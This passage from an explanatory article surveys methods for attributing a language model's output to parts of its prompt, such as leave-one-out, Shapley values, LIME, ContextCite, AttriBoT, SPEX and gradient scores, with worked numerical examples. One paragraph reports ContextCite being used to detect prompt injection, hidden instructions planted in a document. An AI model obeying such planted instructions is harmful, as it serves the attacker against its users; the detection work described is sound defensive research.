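4. Run the model on each version and record the target.
5. Convert the recorded values into one score per part.

If the model's probabilities are available, step 4 does not require generating new text. The software runs an ablated prompt and the original response through the model once and reads off the response's probability. Each such run is a forward pass, and researchers usually measure how much computation a method needs by counting forward passes. To explain one sentence of a long response, they keep the earlier part of the response fixed and use only that sentence's probability.

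These scores measure what caused an output, unlike the citations that many chatbots attach to their answers. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the text that led the model to make a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports the statement. Suppose a document says that a museum closes at five on Sundays, and the model wrongly states that it closes at five every day. A corroborative method has nothing to cite, because nothing in the document supports the statement. A contributive method should still find the sentence about Sundays, because removing it makes the mistake less likely.

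### What stands in for a removed part

The simplest method is to delete the part and close the gap, as ContextCite does with sentences. The remaining text is usually grammatical, although a later "she" or "this" may lose its meaning. Deleting smaller parts does more damage, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace them with a mask marker or with text that another language model writes to fit the gap. A marker keeps the part's position but can itself affect the output, as the underscore did in the experiment on "3+2=".

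Shilpika and colleagues average over every possible token instead, and the weights in that average determine what the score means. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a candidate token t is proportional to

p(t | text before it) × p(text after it | text before it, t)

The averaged score measures only the information that a token adds to the rest of the prompt. Suppose that, given the rest of "Is this the Krusty Krab?", the model assigns 99 percent probability to "usty" as the token after the first " Kr". The original prompt then gets 99 percent of the weight in the average, so the score of "usty" can be no higher than log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. Deleting the token might change the output much more.

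A negative score means that the average substitute would have made the response more likely than the user's token did. In one of Shilpika and colleagues' tests, the prompt began with the word "Passage", which Llama-3.2-1B reads as two tokens, and the second, "age", had a negative score. The model ranked "entence", as in "Sentence", above it. Substituting it made the prompt begin with the non-word "Passentence", yet the model's response changed from confused to coherent. The method requires a lot of computation because it evaluates every token in the vocabulary at every position. Shilpika and colleagues used short prompts and models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

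In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) swap each word for near-synonyms instead of removing it. For example, they replace "defendant" with "accused", "respondent" or "litigant". This measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in wording, which can differ greatly from how much a word contributes. If a patient's record mentions "edema", changing it to "swelling" may leave the diagnosis the same, while deleting it may change the diagnosis completely. The word would then score low when swapped and high when deleted, and both scores would be correct.

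### Three scores for the same sentence

The rule that converts measurements into scores matters just as much. Suppose a prompt contains a question and four sentences. Sentences A, B and C each state the answer, and D is irrelevant. The model gives the answer with probability 0.9 if at least one of A, B and C is present, and 0.1 otherwise.

In the usual version of leave-one-out, which Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, take as their standard, the score of part i is

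log p(response | full prompt) − log p(response | prompt without part i)

Suppose the scores use plain probabilities. Removing A leaves B and C, so the probability stays at 0.9 and A scores 0. B, C and D also score 0. These scores are correct, since no single sentence was necessary, but a reader who saw four zeros might conclude that the prompt had no effect.

The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the parts could arrive, gives credit to all three. In the standard formula, d is the number of parts, S is any set of parts that excludes part i, |S| is the size of that set, and f(S) is the target when only the parts in S are present:

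Shapley value of i = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The factor with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. In the example, A raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 if it is added before B and C, and has no effect otherwise. It comes first among the three in one-third of the orders, so its value is 0.8 / 3, or about 0.267. B and C have the same value, and D has 0. The values sum to 0.8, the difference between the probability with the full prompt and with the empty one.

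SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies Shapley values to the predictions of machine-learning models. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the sources behind an AI search engine's answer, uses full Shapley values as the reference for judging other methods. The exact formula is hard to compute because it requires the target's value for every subset of the parts. Four sentences have 16 subsets, 15 have 32,768, and 98 have about 3 × 10²⁹. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduce the computation by considering only removals within a small window around each part.

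A linear surrogate model is a simple equation that imitates the language model on variants of one prompt. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. It creates many ablated versions and finds the weights w that minimise

Σ over versions k of π(k) × [ f(k) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ(k) ]²

Here f(k) is the target for version k, and zᵢ(k) is 1 if that version contains part i and 0 otherwise. The factor π(k) gives more influence to versions that resemble the original prompt. The fitted weight wᵢ is the score of part i. *Explainability of Large Language Models using SMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025), for example, measures resemblance by the distance in meaning between the words of the version and those of the original prompt. Its target is the distance between the model's outputs for those two prompts, so the scores show that a word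 mattered but not which responses it favoured.

Suppose a researcher fits such an equation to the four-sentence prompt, dropping each sentence with a 50% chance and counting every version equally. When A is present, the probability is always 0.9. When A is absent, B or C is present in three-quarters of the versions, so the average probability is 0.7. A's weight is the difference, 0.2.

| Method | A, B and C, each | D | Total | Question that the score answers |
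|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | Would the answer become less likely if only this sentence were missing? |
| Shapley value | 0.267 | 0 | 0.8 | What is this sentence's fair share of the prompt's total effect? |
| Linear fit | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | How much does this sentence help on average, if each of the others has an even chance of being there? |

The last two methods are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the solution to a weighted linear fit in which nearly full and nearly empty prompts get the most weight. The difference between 0.267 and 0.2 therefore comes entirely from how the methods weight the ablated prompts.

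The choice of ablations can also reduce scores to 0. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend a version of LIME that removes only a few parts at a time, because prompts close to the original are more informative about the model's behaviour near it. If it removed at most two of the four sentences at once, a copy of the answer would always remain, so the fit would give every sentence 0. If the window in their window method extends one sentence to each side, B scores above zero because its window covers all three copies of the answer, while A and C score 0 because a copy always lies outside theirs.

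Real documents, like this artificial example, often repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long documents from a standard benchmark. For about one question in five, a fact needed for the answer also appeared in a place the benchmark's evidence labels had missed, often in a sentence restating a value from a chart. This was true of 14 of the 26 questions on financial reports. Claude, an AI model, labelled the copies, and two human reviewers who checked a sample found that it had missed copies more often than it had invented them.

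Yuan and colleagues then masked the evidence for questions that four models had answered correctly. When they masked only the labelled location, GPT-6.1 Sol still correctly answered 94 percent of the questions whose evidence had a copy elsewhere. When they masked every known copy, it answered 53 percent. Across the four models, between 41 and 56 percent of the answers stayed correct when only the labelled location was masked but not when every known copy was. These figures come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the drop is large in all four. The answers that stayed correct with every known copy masked may have come from the model's own knowledge, a guess or a copy that nobody had found.

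Removing every copy of the fact together tests whether the answer depends on it, a measurement that none of the three scoring rules provides by itself. In the four-sentence example, this gives 0.8. But Yuan and colleagues point out that it does not identify which copy the model used. If A and B both state the answer, removing A, B or both produces the same results whichever one the model read.

### ContextCite

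ContextCite is a linear surrogate for long contexts, such as a set of news articles or a Wikipedia page, which have so many sentences that other methods are slow. Cohen-Wang and colleagues represent each ablation as a vector v, with a 1 for each sentence they keep and a 0 for each sentence they remove. They choose these vectors uniformly at random, so each ablation removes about half of the context. For each vector, they compute f(v), the probability that the model assigns to the original response.

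They do not fit the equation to f(v) directly, and the four-sentence example shows why. The linear fit there has a constant of 0.5, so with A, B and C all present it predicts a probability of 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1, which is impossible. ContextCite avoids this by converting each probability to a logit:

g(v) = log [ f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ]

The logit can be any number, positive or negative, and converting a prediction back always gives a probability between 0 and 1. For long responses, whose probabilities are tiny, it is almost the same as the log-probability. (It is not the same as the network's logits for single tokens.)

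The last step is the fit itself. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights. It chooses a constant b and weights w to minimise

Σ over ablations of [ g(v) − b − Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ ]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The second term pushes the weights of unhelpful sentences to exactly zero, and a larger λ removes more of them. The remaining weights are the attribution scores. A weight of 2 means that including the sentence multiplies the odds of the response by e², or about 7.4.

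Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 ablations to study how Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit them perfectly. LASSO can succeed if only a few sentences matter, which the researchers found was often true in summarisation and question answering. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the response. A plot of the logits for random ablations showed four clusters, one for each combination of the two sentences being present or absent. The effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one, so a linear equation described the model well.

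The method works less well when a prompt repeats a fact. With logits, an unpenalised fit to the four-sentence example gives A, B and C a weight of 1.10 each. It now predicts a plausible 0.96 for the full prompt, where the true value is 0.9, but it predicts 0.5 when all three sentences are missing, where the true value is 0.1. No equation that adds up separate effects can express the rule that any one of three sentences is enough. Such joint effects need the methods in the next section.

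Sampling adds to the problem. A random ablation removes all three copies of a fact one time in eight, so a set of 32 ablations includes about four that show the output depends on it. With five copies, the expected number falls to one, and more than a third of sets would include none. From those sets, the fit would get no evidence that the fact mattered.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two models on three benchmarks. With 32 ablations, it matched or outperformed leave-one-out and several methods that use the model's internal signals, and its results improved further with up to 256 ablations. They also used it to detect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions to the model in a document. When an attack had succeeded, the hidden instruction received the highest score in the context more than 95 percent of the time. This case favours the method because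 the hidden instruction is usually the only text in the context that calls for the attacker's response. In another test, Llama-3-8B answered questions better when it was given only the highest-scoring sentences instead of the full context.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Leave-one-out needs one forward pass for the full prompt and another for each part, so a context of 98 sentences takes 99 passes. For a large model and a long document, this can take far more compute than generating the response. AttriBoT is a collection of shortcuts that approximate the same scores.

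Software can speed up ablation by storing and reusing the model's internal results, which changes the scores only by small rounding differences. A language model reads from left to right, so its results for each token don't depend on later tokens. If an ablation removes sentence 60, everything the model computed for the first 59 sentences is still valid. Reusing these results should save about half of the work. In practice, Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times.

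AttriBoT can also score paragraphs before sentences. Suppose a document has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each. The software removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the two whose removal matters most, and scores their 20 sentences in a document containing only those two paragraphs. This takes the equivalent of about 14 passes over the full document, compared with about 100 for removing each sentence from the full document in turn. The shortcut assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions draw on several Wikipedia articles, the correlation between the paragraph score and that sum was 0.97 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

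Using a smaller model to compute the scores reduces computation the most. The smaller model computes how probable the large model's response is under each ablation, without generating any text itself. On HotpotQA, the correlation with the 70-billion-parameter model's scores was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family and 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter one. A small model can also narrow down the passages before the large model scores those that remain. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-scoring passages included 85 percent of the passages with exceptionally high scores in the large model.

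Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in some settings, and scoring a response then took about one-thirtieth as long as generating it. For the same computing time, they identified the passages that mattered most to the large model's response more accurately than the other methods Liu and colleagues tested, including ContextCite. The comparison treated exact leave-one-out scores as correct, which somewhat favours AttriBoT because ContextCite's scores measure something different.

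Repeated facts undermine two of the shortcuts. If A, B and C are in the same paragraph, the paragraph scores 0.8 while its sentences' scores add up to 0. If they are in three different paragraphs, each paragraph scores 0, and which ones survive the first round is random. If only A's paragraph survives, A scores 0.8 in the shortened document, although its exact leave-one-out score is 0. Using a small model as a stand-in for a large one can also mislead. The large model may have learned a fact in training that the small one can get only from the document, so removing the sentence that states it may change only the small model's output.

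### When only text comes back

Without probabilities, the researcher has to generate a new response to each ablated prompt and measure its similarity to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several measures. The simplest is the angle between the two responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Another uses a second language model to compute how probable the original response would be given the new one. A third uses a model trained to predict whether one text implies another.

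Scoring a token by how much masking it changes the output's meaning can work better than scoring it by the change in probability. In *PromptExp*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) masked one token at a time in prompts that asked GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 whether a sentence was positive or negative. They scored the tokens by comparing outputs in three ways, using log-probability, shared words and embeddings, which represent meaning. To test the scores, they altered the highest-scoring tokens and counted how often the model's answer changed. The embedding-based scores did best.

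The version with log-probabilities was at a disadvantage, however, because GPT-3.5's service reported probabilities for only the most likely tokens. When an original token was no longer among them, Dong and colleagues recorded its log-probability as zero, which means a probability of 1. If masking an important word made the original output very unlikely, the method could therefore treat that output as certain and give the word a low score.

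To allow for random variation, Rauba and colleagues compare groups of responses. They sample 40 responses to the original prompt and 40 to the prompt with one word swapped, convert them all to embeddings, and compute the energy distance:

energy distance = 2 × (average distance between the groups) − (average distance within the first group) − (average distance within the second)

If the swap has no effect, responses from different groups are about as far apart as responses from the same group, and the energy distance is close to zero. Suppose the average distance is 0.10 within each group and 0.14 between them. The energy distance is then 2 × 0.14 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.08. Hackmann and colleagues did not correct their word-importance scores by subtracting the variation within each group.

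To test whether the distance of 0.08 could be due to chance, Rauba and colleagues use a permutation test. They shuffle all 80 responses, split them into two groups of 40, recompute the distance, and repeat this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance of at least 0.08. If 5 of the 500 do, the p-value is 0.01, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

Rauba and colleagues repeat the procedure for several synonyms of each word and average the p-values, which makes real effects easy to miss. If one synonym has a p-value of 0.001 and two others have 0.5, the average is 0.33, and the word appears to have no effect. In a demonstration with a patient's medical record, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect. They take this as a sign that the model is stable, but averaging the p-values may partly explain the result.

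They also ranked the words by score for seven models and found little agreement. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. Different models may well rely on different words, but if most words have no detectable effect, their order is largely random and two runs of the same model could also disagree. Repeating the ranking for each model on fresh samples would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

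A significant result also does not show why the responses changed. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that models may react to any edit, regardless of its meaning, so researchers should compare the effect of a swap with the effects of edits that ought to make no difference. Even without these comparisons, Rauba and colleagues' procedure takes about 6,000 responses for a prompt of 50 different words with three synonyms each.

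### A surrogate trained in advance

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, do most of this work once for each model instead of once for each prompt. They collect prompts and responses from the model they want to explain and train a small network on them. The network takes a prompt and a response, both split into sentences, and computes a single number called the energy. A low energy means the two belong together.

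The network learns by contrast. For each genuine pair, the training program also creates false ones. Some have a response from a human or another language model, so the network learns what this particular model's responses are like. Others combine part of a prompt with part of an unrelated response, so it learns which prompt sentences go with which response sentences. With h = exp(−energy / τ), where τ is a constant, training minimises

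− log [ h(genuine pair) / (h(genuine pair) + Σ h(false pairs)) ]

The training loss falls as the genuine pair's energy drops below that of the false pairs. Both kinds of contrast were necessary. A network trained only to recognise the model's style was easily distracted by openings such as "Okay!", and when Rezaee and colleagues trained one only on mismatched fragments, the next stage of training failed.

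The next stage trains a second network, the interpreter, to select the prompt sentences that influenced a given sentence of the response. It learns to make the energy low for the sentences it selects and high for those it leaves out, with a penalty for selecting too many. Once trained, it can explain a new response without querying the original model.

Rezaee and colleagues tested the interpreter on short biographies that Llama-3.1-8B wrote from lists of facts. They ran the model again with only the selected facts, then with only the unselected ones, and scored how well each run preserved the original sentence. The table shows the first score minus the second, so higher is better. Depending on the column, the score measures whether the new text implies the original sentence, how close the two are in meaning, or how probable the original sentence remains.

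| How the facts were selected | Implication | Closeness in meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, using text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words between fact and sentence | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Llama's own opinion | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

On implication, which Rezaee and colleagues regard as the best measure, the interpreter comes close to LIME and to the 0.123 scored by leave-one-out with access to the model's probabilities. On the other two measures, it does much worse than looking for shared words, partly because a biography written from a list of facts repeats much of their wording. The results for Gemma-2-9B are similar, except that Gemma's own assessment scored higher than the interpreter on implication, by 0.289 to 0.228.

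These figures depend on how many facts each method selects. A method that selected the whole list would get an excellent result, since the model would have every fact in the first run and none in the second. Random choice may do so badly mainly because it selects few facts.

The interpreter's scores also differ in meaning from those of the other methods, because it never removes anything from the prompt it is explaining. Rezaee and colleagues describe its scores as observational, not causal. It has learned which prompt sentences tend to accompany which response sentences. If a prompt states a fact that the model learned in training, the interpreter will probably select that sentence, even though the model would have given the same answer without it. Its scores are therefore closer to what Cohen-Wang and colleagues call corroborative attribution than to contributive attribution.

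Training the interpreter took 20,000 queries to the original model. Rezaee and colleagues compare this with a version of LIME that uses 1,000 queries per prompt, so the interpreter uses fewer queries overall after 20 prompts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest about ten queries per part, or 150 for a prompt of 15 sentences. Compared with that method, the interpreter would use fewer queries only after more than 130 prompts. It would also need new training for each model and, for now, for each type of task. Training an interpreter therefore suits a company that checks thousands of similar prompts to one model better than someone who wants to understand a single response.

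## Effects that arise only from parts in combination

Suppose a prompt asks a question whose correct answer is "yes" and adds two instructions. Instruction A is "Give the opposite of the correct answer", and instruction B is "Swap yes and no in your final reply". With either instruction alone, a model that follows instructions perfectly answers "no". With both, the reversals cancel and it answers "yes", as it does with neither.

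Let a be +1 when A is present and −1 when it is absent, and define b the same way for B. Score "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1.

| Instructions in the prompt | a | b | ab | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes (+1) |
| A only | +1 | −1 | −1 | no (−1) |
| B only | −1 | +1 | −1 | no (−1) |
| neither | −1 | −1 | +1 | yes (+1) |

The answer equals ab in every row. A linear surrogate fitted to these four rows gives both instructions a weight of zero, because the answer is "yes" half the time whether or not A is present, and the same is true of B. Their Shapley values are also zero. Yet removing either instruction from the full prompt reverses the answer, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 2. But someone who adds the two scores would expect removing both instructions to have a larger effect, when it has none.

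An interaction is a combined effect of several parts that differs from the sum of their separate effects. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, although only the combination makes the review positive.

### Writing the output as a sum over subsets

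For two parts, one equation can fit any four outputs exactly:

f = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₁₂ab

It has four unknown coefficients, and there are four prompts to measure. For the two reversals, c₁₂ is 1 and the rest are 0. With n parts, each coded as xᵢ = +1 or −1, the equation needs one term for every subset S of the parts:

f(x) = Σ over S of F(S) × (product of xᵢ for all i in S)

This is the Boolean Fourier transform. Each part is either in a subset or not, so n parts have 2ⁿ subsets and the equation has 2ⁿ terms. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove that every function of such variables has exactly one expansion of this form. To construct it, take any one ablation and multiply together (1 + xᵢ)/2 for each part that is present and (1 − xᵢ)/2 for each part that is absent. The product is 1 for that ablation and 0 for every other. Multiplying each such product by the model's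 output for its ablation, and adding up the results, gives a formula that is right everywhere. Expanding the brackets then leaves one term per subset. *FourierSAT* (2019) gives the formula for each coefficient:

F(S) = average over all 2ⁿ ablations of [ f(x) × (product of xᵢ for all i in S) ]

The transform can express rules that defeat a linear equation. In the earlier example, any one of three sentences was enough to raise the probability of the answer from 0.1 to 0.9. The expansion is

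f = 0.8 + 0.1(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 0.1(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 0.1x₁x₂x₃

The negative terms for pairs reflect redundancy, since a second copy adds less when the first is already there. The expansion also explains why the linear fit gave each sentence 0.2 and the Shapley value gave it 0.267. Adding a sentence moves its x from −1 to +1, so the linear weight is twice the coefficient, or 0.2. Kang and colleagues derive a similar formula for the Shapley value. With present parts coded as +1, it is

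Shapley value of i = 2 × Σ over odd-sized S containing i of F(S) / |S|

Here that is 2 × (0.1 + 0.1/3), or 0.267. Subsets with an even number of parts drop out of the formula, so the two reversals score zero.

A long prompt has too many coefficients to measure them all. If only a hundred or so are large, a sparse formula containing just those terms could predict the output well, and a few thousand measurements might be enough to find them. But nobody knows in advance which subsets matter. Earlier methods estimated a coefficient for every subset up to a fixed size, but a prompt with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Kang and colleagues note that existing benchmarks for such methods stopped at about 20 parts.

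### How SPEX finds the large terms

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) handles about 1,000 parts without listing the possible interactions. It replaces removed parts with a placeholder for an unknown word. For generated text, it explains the original response's average log-probability per token.

First, SPEX uses ablations that mix the coefficients in a known way. It draws eight random sets of parts. Each of the 2⁸ = 256 ways to select some, all or none of these sets produces one ablation, which keeps the parts that belong to an odd number of the selected sets. A Fourier transform of the 256 results gives 256 totals, and every coefficient in the full expansion contributes to exactly one of them. In the example of the two reversals, if a researcher runs only the prompt with both instructions and the prompt with neither, ab is 1 both times, so the researcher can calculate the total c₀ + c₁₂ but not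 how much each coefficient contributes. When few coefficients are large, many of the totals contain only one large coefficient.

To find which subset that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the 256 ablations with a fixed group of parts flipped, so that present parts become absent and vice versa. A coefficient changes sign if its subset contains an odd number of the flipped parts, and otherwise stays the same. In the example, flipping B changes the two prompts into "A only" and "B only", and the total goes from +1 to −1. The large coefficient must therefore belong to the interaction, since the constant c₀ would not have changed sign.

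Each flip gives one yes-or-no fact about the subset. For 1,000 parts, flipping them one at a time would take 1,000 flips, but SPEX needs only 55 because it takes its flips from a BCH code, a kind of error-correcting code. The small coefficients in each total act as noise and can make a sign come out wrong. With the settings Kang and colleagues used, basic decoding is guaranteed to succeed if the number of parts in the subset plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. It can therefore identify a pair despite three wrong signs, but it can identify a subset of five only if every sign is right.

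Decoding can fail when two large coefficients fall into the same total. SPEX therefore runs the procedure with three independent draws of the eight random sets, since coefficients that collide in one draw will probably be separate in another. It also subtracts each coefficient it identifies from the totals that contain it, which may leave another large coefficient on its own, and repeats this until it finds no more. For 1,000 parts, SPEX needs 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model calls, where 56 counts the unflipped ablations and the 55 flips.

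### How well the recovered formula predicts the model

Kang and colleagues tested the formulas on 10,000 new random ablations of each prompt. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The table compares SPEX with the best linear fit and with a method that lists every interaction up to a fixed size.

| Task and prompt length | Best linear fit | Listing every interaction | SPEX |
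|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 (up to four parts) | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 (pairs) | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | not feasible | 0.71 |
| Questions on Wikipedia articles, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.72 (up to three parts) | 0.67 |
| Questions on Wikipedia articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | not feasible | 0.63 |
| Questions on one passage, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | not feasible | 0.55 |

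The perfect score on the shortest reviews means little because a ten-word review has only 1,024 possible ablations, far fewer than the 16,128 calls in the budget. Listing every interaction was about as accurate as SPEX where it was feasible, so the main advantage of SPEX is that it works on longer prompts. For the longest reviews, its formulas had an average of only 82 terms, which supports the assumption of sparsity, although they left 29 percent of the variance unexplained. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which studies supervised fine-tuning, also found that the vast majority of interactions in language models were close to zero. SPEX can still fail on a prompt where many small interactions matter.

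The models were small, with a classifier for the reviews and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for the questions. The random ablations also removed about half of each prompt, so a high R² does not guarantee accurate predictions for small edits.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX on a wrong answer from GPT-4o mini. They gave it a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered "False" 92 percent of the time when asked whether "You should not pull the lever" was true or false. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences, in combination with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. That is plausible,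 but the interaction alone does not establish it.

They checked a similar explanation for Llama 3.2. The puzzle ends with a warning that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. This should make the right answer more likely, but SPEX gave many of the words in that sentence negative scores. When the researchers deleted the sentence, the model's accuracy rose from 11.8 to 20.8 percent.

### Fewer model calls with decision trees

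Tens of thousands of calls to explain one response is too many for most uses of a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number about tenfold for the same accuracy. They estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 calls for a prompt of 100 parts, so ProxySPEX would need about 2,000.

Besides sparsity, ProxySPEX relies on interactions being what Butler and colleagues call hierarchical, meaning that large interactions usually occur together with large effects of their subsets. If three words interact strongly, for example, pairs of them usually do too. Butler and colleagues took the subsets with the largest coefficients for each prompt and dropped one part at a time from each. On average, more than 80 percent of the resulting smaller subsets also had coefficients among the largest.

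The method runs the model on random ablations and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the results. These are small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree for the film review might first check whether "fails" is present and then whether "never" is. Parts on the same path through a tree can interact. An exact procedure converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, and about 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set. The method cut running time by a factor of about three for film reviews and five for matching images with captions. These savings were smaller than the saving in model calls, partly because training the trees takes time.

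The two reversals are a hard case for this method. A decision tree picks its first question according to how much the answer improves its predictions. Knowing only whether A is present, or only whether B is, does not improve them, so in a prompt with hundreds of parts nothing leads the tree to start with either. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in a simulation with ten interactions of five parts each and no smaller effects. SPEX does not need a hierarchy. How often real prompts contain such interactions is unclear, because the 80 percent figure comes from the review classifier and the model that matches images with captions, neither of which generates text.

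Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also point out that even a perfect conversion gives the interactions in the trees, which may differ from those in the language model. Their method, ProxySHAP, can estimate the difference from the trees' errors and add it back. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, mostly tables rather than text. However, the correction becomes noisier as interactions get larger and prompts get longer. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for prompts with fewer than 30 parts, or when the number of calls is much greater than nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of parts in the prompt and k is the most parts an interaction can have. For triples in a prompt of 100 parts, that means far more than 10,000 calls. Explanations of long prompts therefore usually have to rely on the uncorrected trees.

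### Searching for words that matter together

*JoPA* (joint prompt attribution; Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) searches directly for the set of words whose joint removal changes the response most. This may be enough for someone who wants to know which few words a response depends on and doesn't need a formula for every ablation. In the paper's example prompt, "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", removing only "doctor" or only "patient" changes the response little, because each word implies the other. Leave-one-out therefore gives both words low scores and ranks "his" highest.

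JoPA fixes the number of tokens to remove, k, and looks for the set of that size that maximises

p(response | full prompt) − p(response | prompt without the set)

Checking every set would be slow, since even a 100-token prompt has 161,700 triples. JoPA starts with the k tokens with the largest gradients. It then repeatedly proposes swapping a token in the set for one outside it, favouring tokens with large gradients, and keeps the swap if it makes the original response less probable. Computing the gradient requires white-box access, so JoPA can't explain a commercial model from outside.

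An earlier version of the paper, *XPROMPT* (2024), reports tests with k = 3 on two models with 7 billion parameters. On news texts, removing the three tokens that the search chose reduced Llama 2's probability for its original response to 60 percent of its former value. Removing the three tokens that leave-one-out scored highest reduced it to 91 percent, and removing three random tokens reduced it to 94 percent. In the other five combinations of model and dataset, the search beat leave-one-out by only 3 to 7 percentage points. The search had an advantage on this measure because it optimised the probability directly, but the newly generated responses also shared less wording with the originals.

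The words JoPA finds depend on the choice of k. When the prompt contains three copies of the answer, a search for the best pair has nothing to guide it, while a search for the best triple finds all three. In the example with two reversals, removing one instruction flips the answer but removing both restores it, so a search with k = 2 would miss the pair that interacts. JoPA is therefore suited to finding words that can stand in for each other, but it can miss words whose effects cancel out.

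### What the reader has to interpret

A list of interactions can describe a model's behaviour more accurately than a list of scores, but it is harder to understand, as Butler and colleagues acknowledge. A formula with 200 terms, for example, is hard to take in at a glance. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) grade several methods on five levels of evidence. They give SPEX the lowest of their three ratings, "Unaddressed", for whether different people would understand its results in the same way, and they note that even researchers find complex interactions between words difficult to interpret. Yu also co-authored SPEX. In the Wikipedia test, SPEX often selected the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. But the annotators had not marked how those sentences combine, so the agreement does not confirm that SPEX got the interactions right.

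Even the meaning of a single term depends on the coding. If 1 stands for present and 0 for absent, the formula for the two reversals changes from ab to

answer = 1 − 2A − 2B + 4AB

Each instruction now has an effect of −2 instead of 0. Both formulas are correct. The coefficient of zero for A in the first formula means that adding A makes no difference on average, over prompts with and without B. The −2 in the second is the effect of adding A when B is absent. The second formula is probably easier to read, since it shows that each instruction alone changes "yes" to "no" and that the two together restore it. Kang and colleagues use the +1 and −1 coding for the calculation because the other coding can amplify measurement noise, and the results are easy to convert afterwards.

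A researcher can also use the interactions without reading them. Butler and colleagues had a computer search the ProxySPEX formula for the set of words whose removal should change the output most, then removed those words from the real prompt. The output changed over 20 percent more than when they removed the words that a linear fit ranked highest. This search gives a short list of words and the measured effect of removing them together, but the researcher still needs the formula to see how the words combine.

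## Tracing influence through the network and through generated reasoning

Removing parts of a prompt shows which of them the output depends on, but it takes many runs of the model and doesn't show how the model gets from prompt to output. With white-box access, researchers can estimate every token's influence from one or two runs. They can also look for intermediate steps, such as a concept that becomes active inside the network even though the prompt doesn't name it.

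### Gradients

A language model first converts each token to an embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Let eᵢ be the embedding of token i, and let f be the target, such as the log-probability of the response. The gradient gᵢ = ∂f/∂eᵢ has one entry for each number in the embedding, which gives the rate at which the target rises as that number increases. Software computes the gradients for all tokens in one backward pass, working through the layers from the output to the prompt. One common way to turn a gradient into a single score is to multiply each entry by the matching number in the embedding and add up the results:

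score of token i = eᵢ · gᵢ

The score estimates how much the target would fall if zeros replaced the embedding. It assumes that the slope at the original prompt stays the same all the way to zero, which is often false. Take the earlier prompt in which three sentences each state the answer, so that the answer has probability 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 otherwise. Let a, b and c run from 0 (sentence absent) to 1 (present), and suppose that the probability varies smoothly in between:

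f = 0.9 − 0.8(1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

The slope with respect to a is 0.8(1 − b)(1 − c). When all three sentences are present, b and c are both 1, so the slope is 0. The gradient therefore gives every sentence a score of zero, as leave-one-out does.

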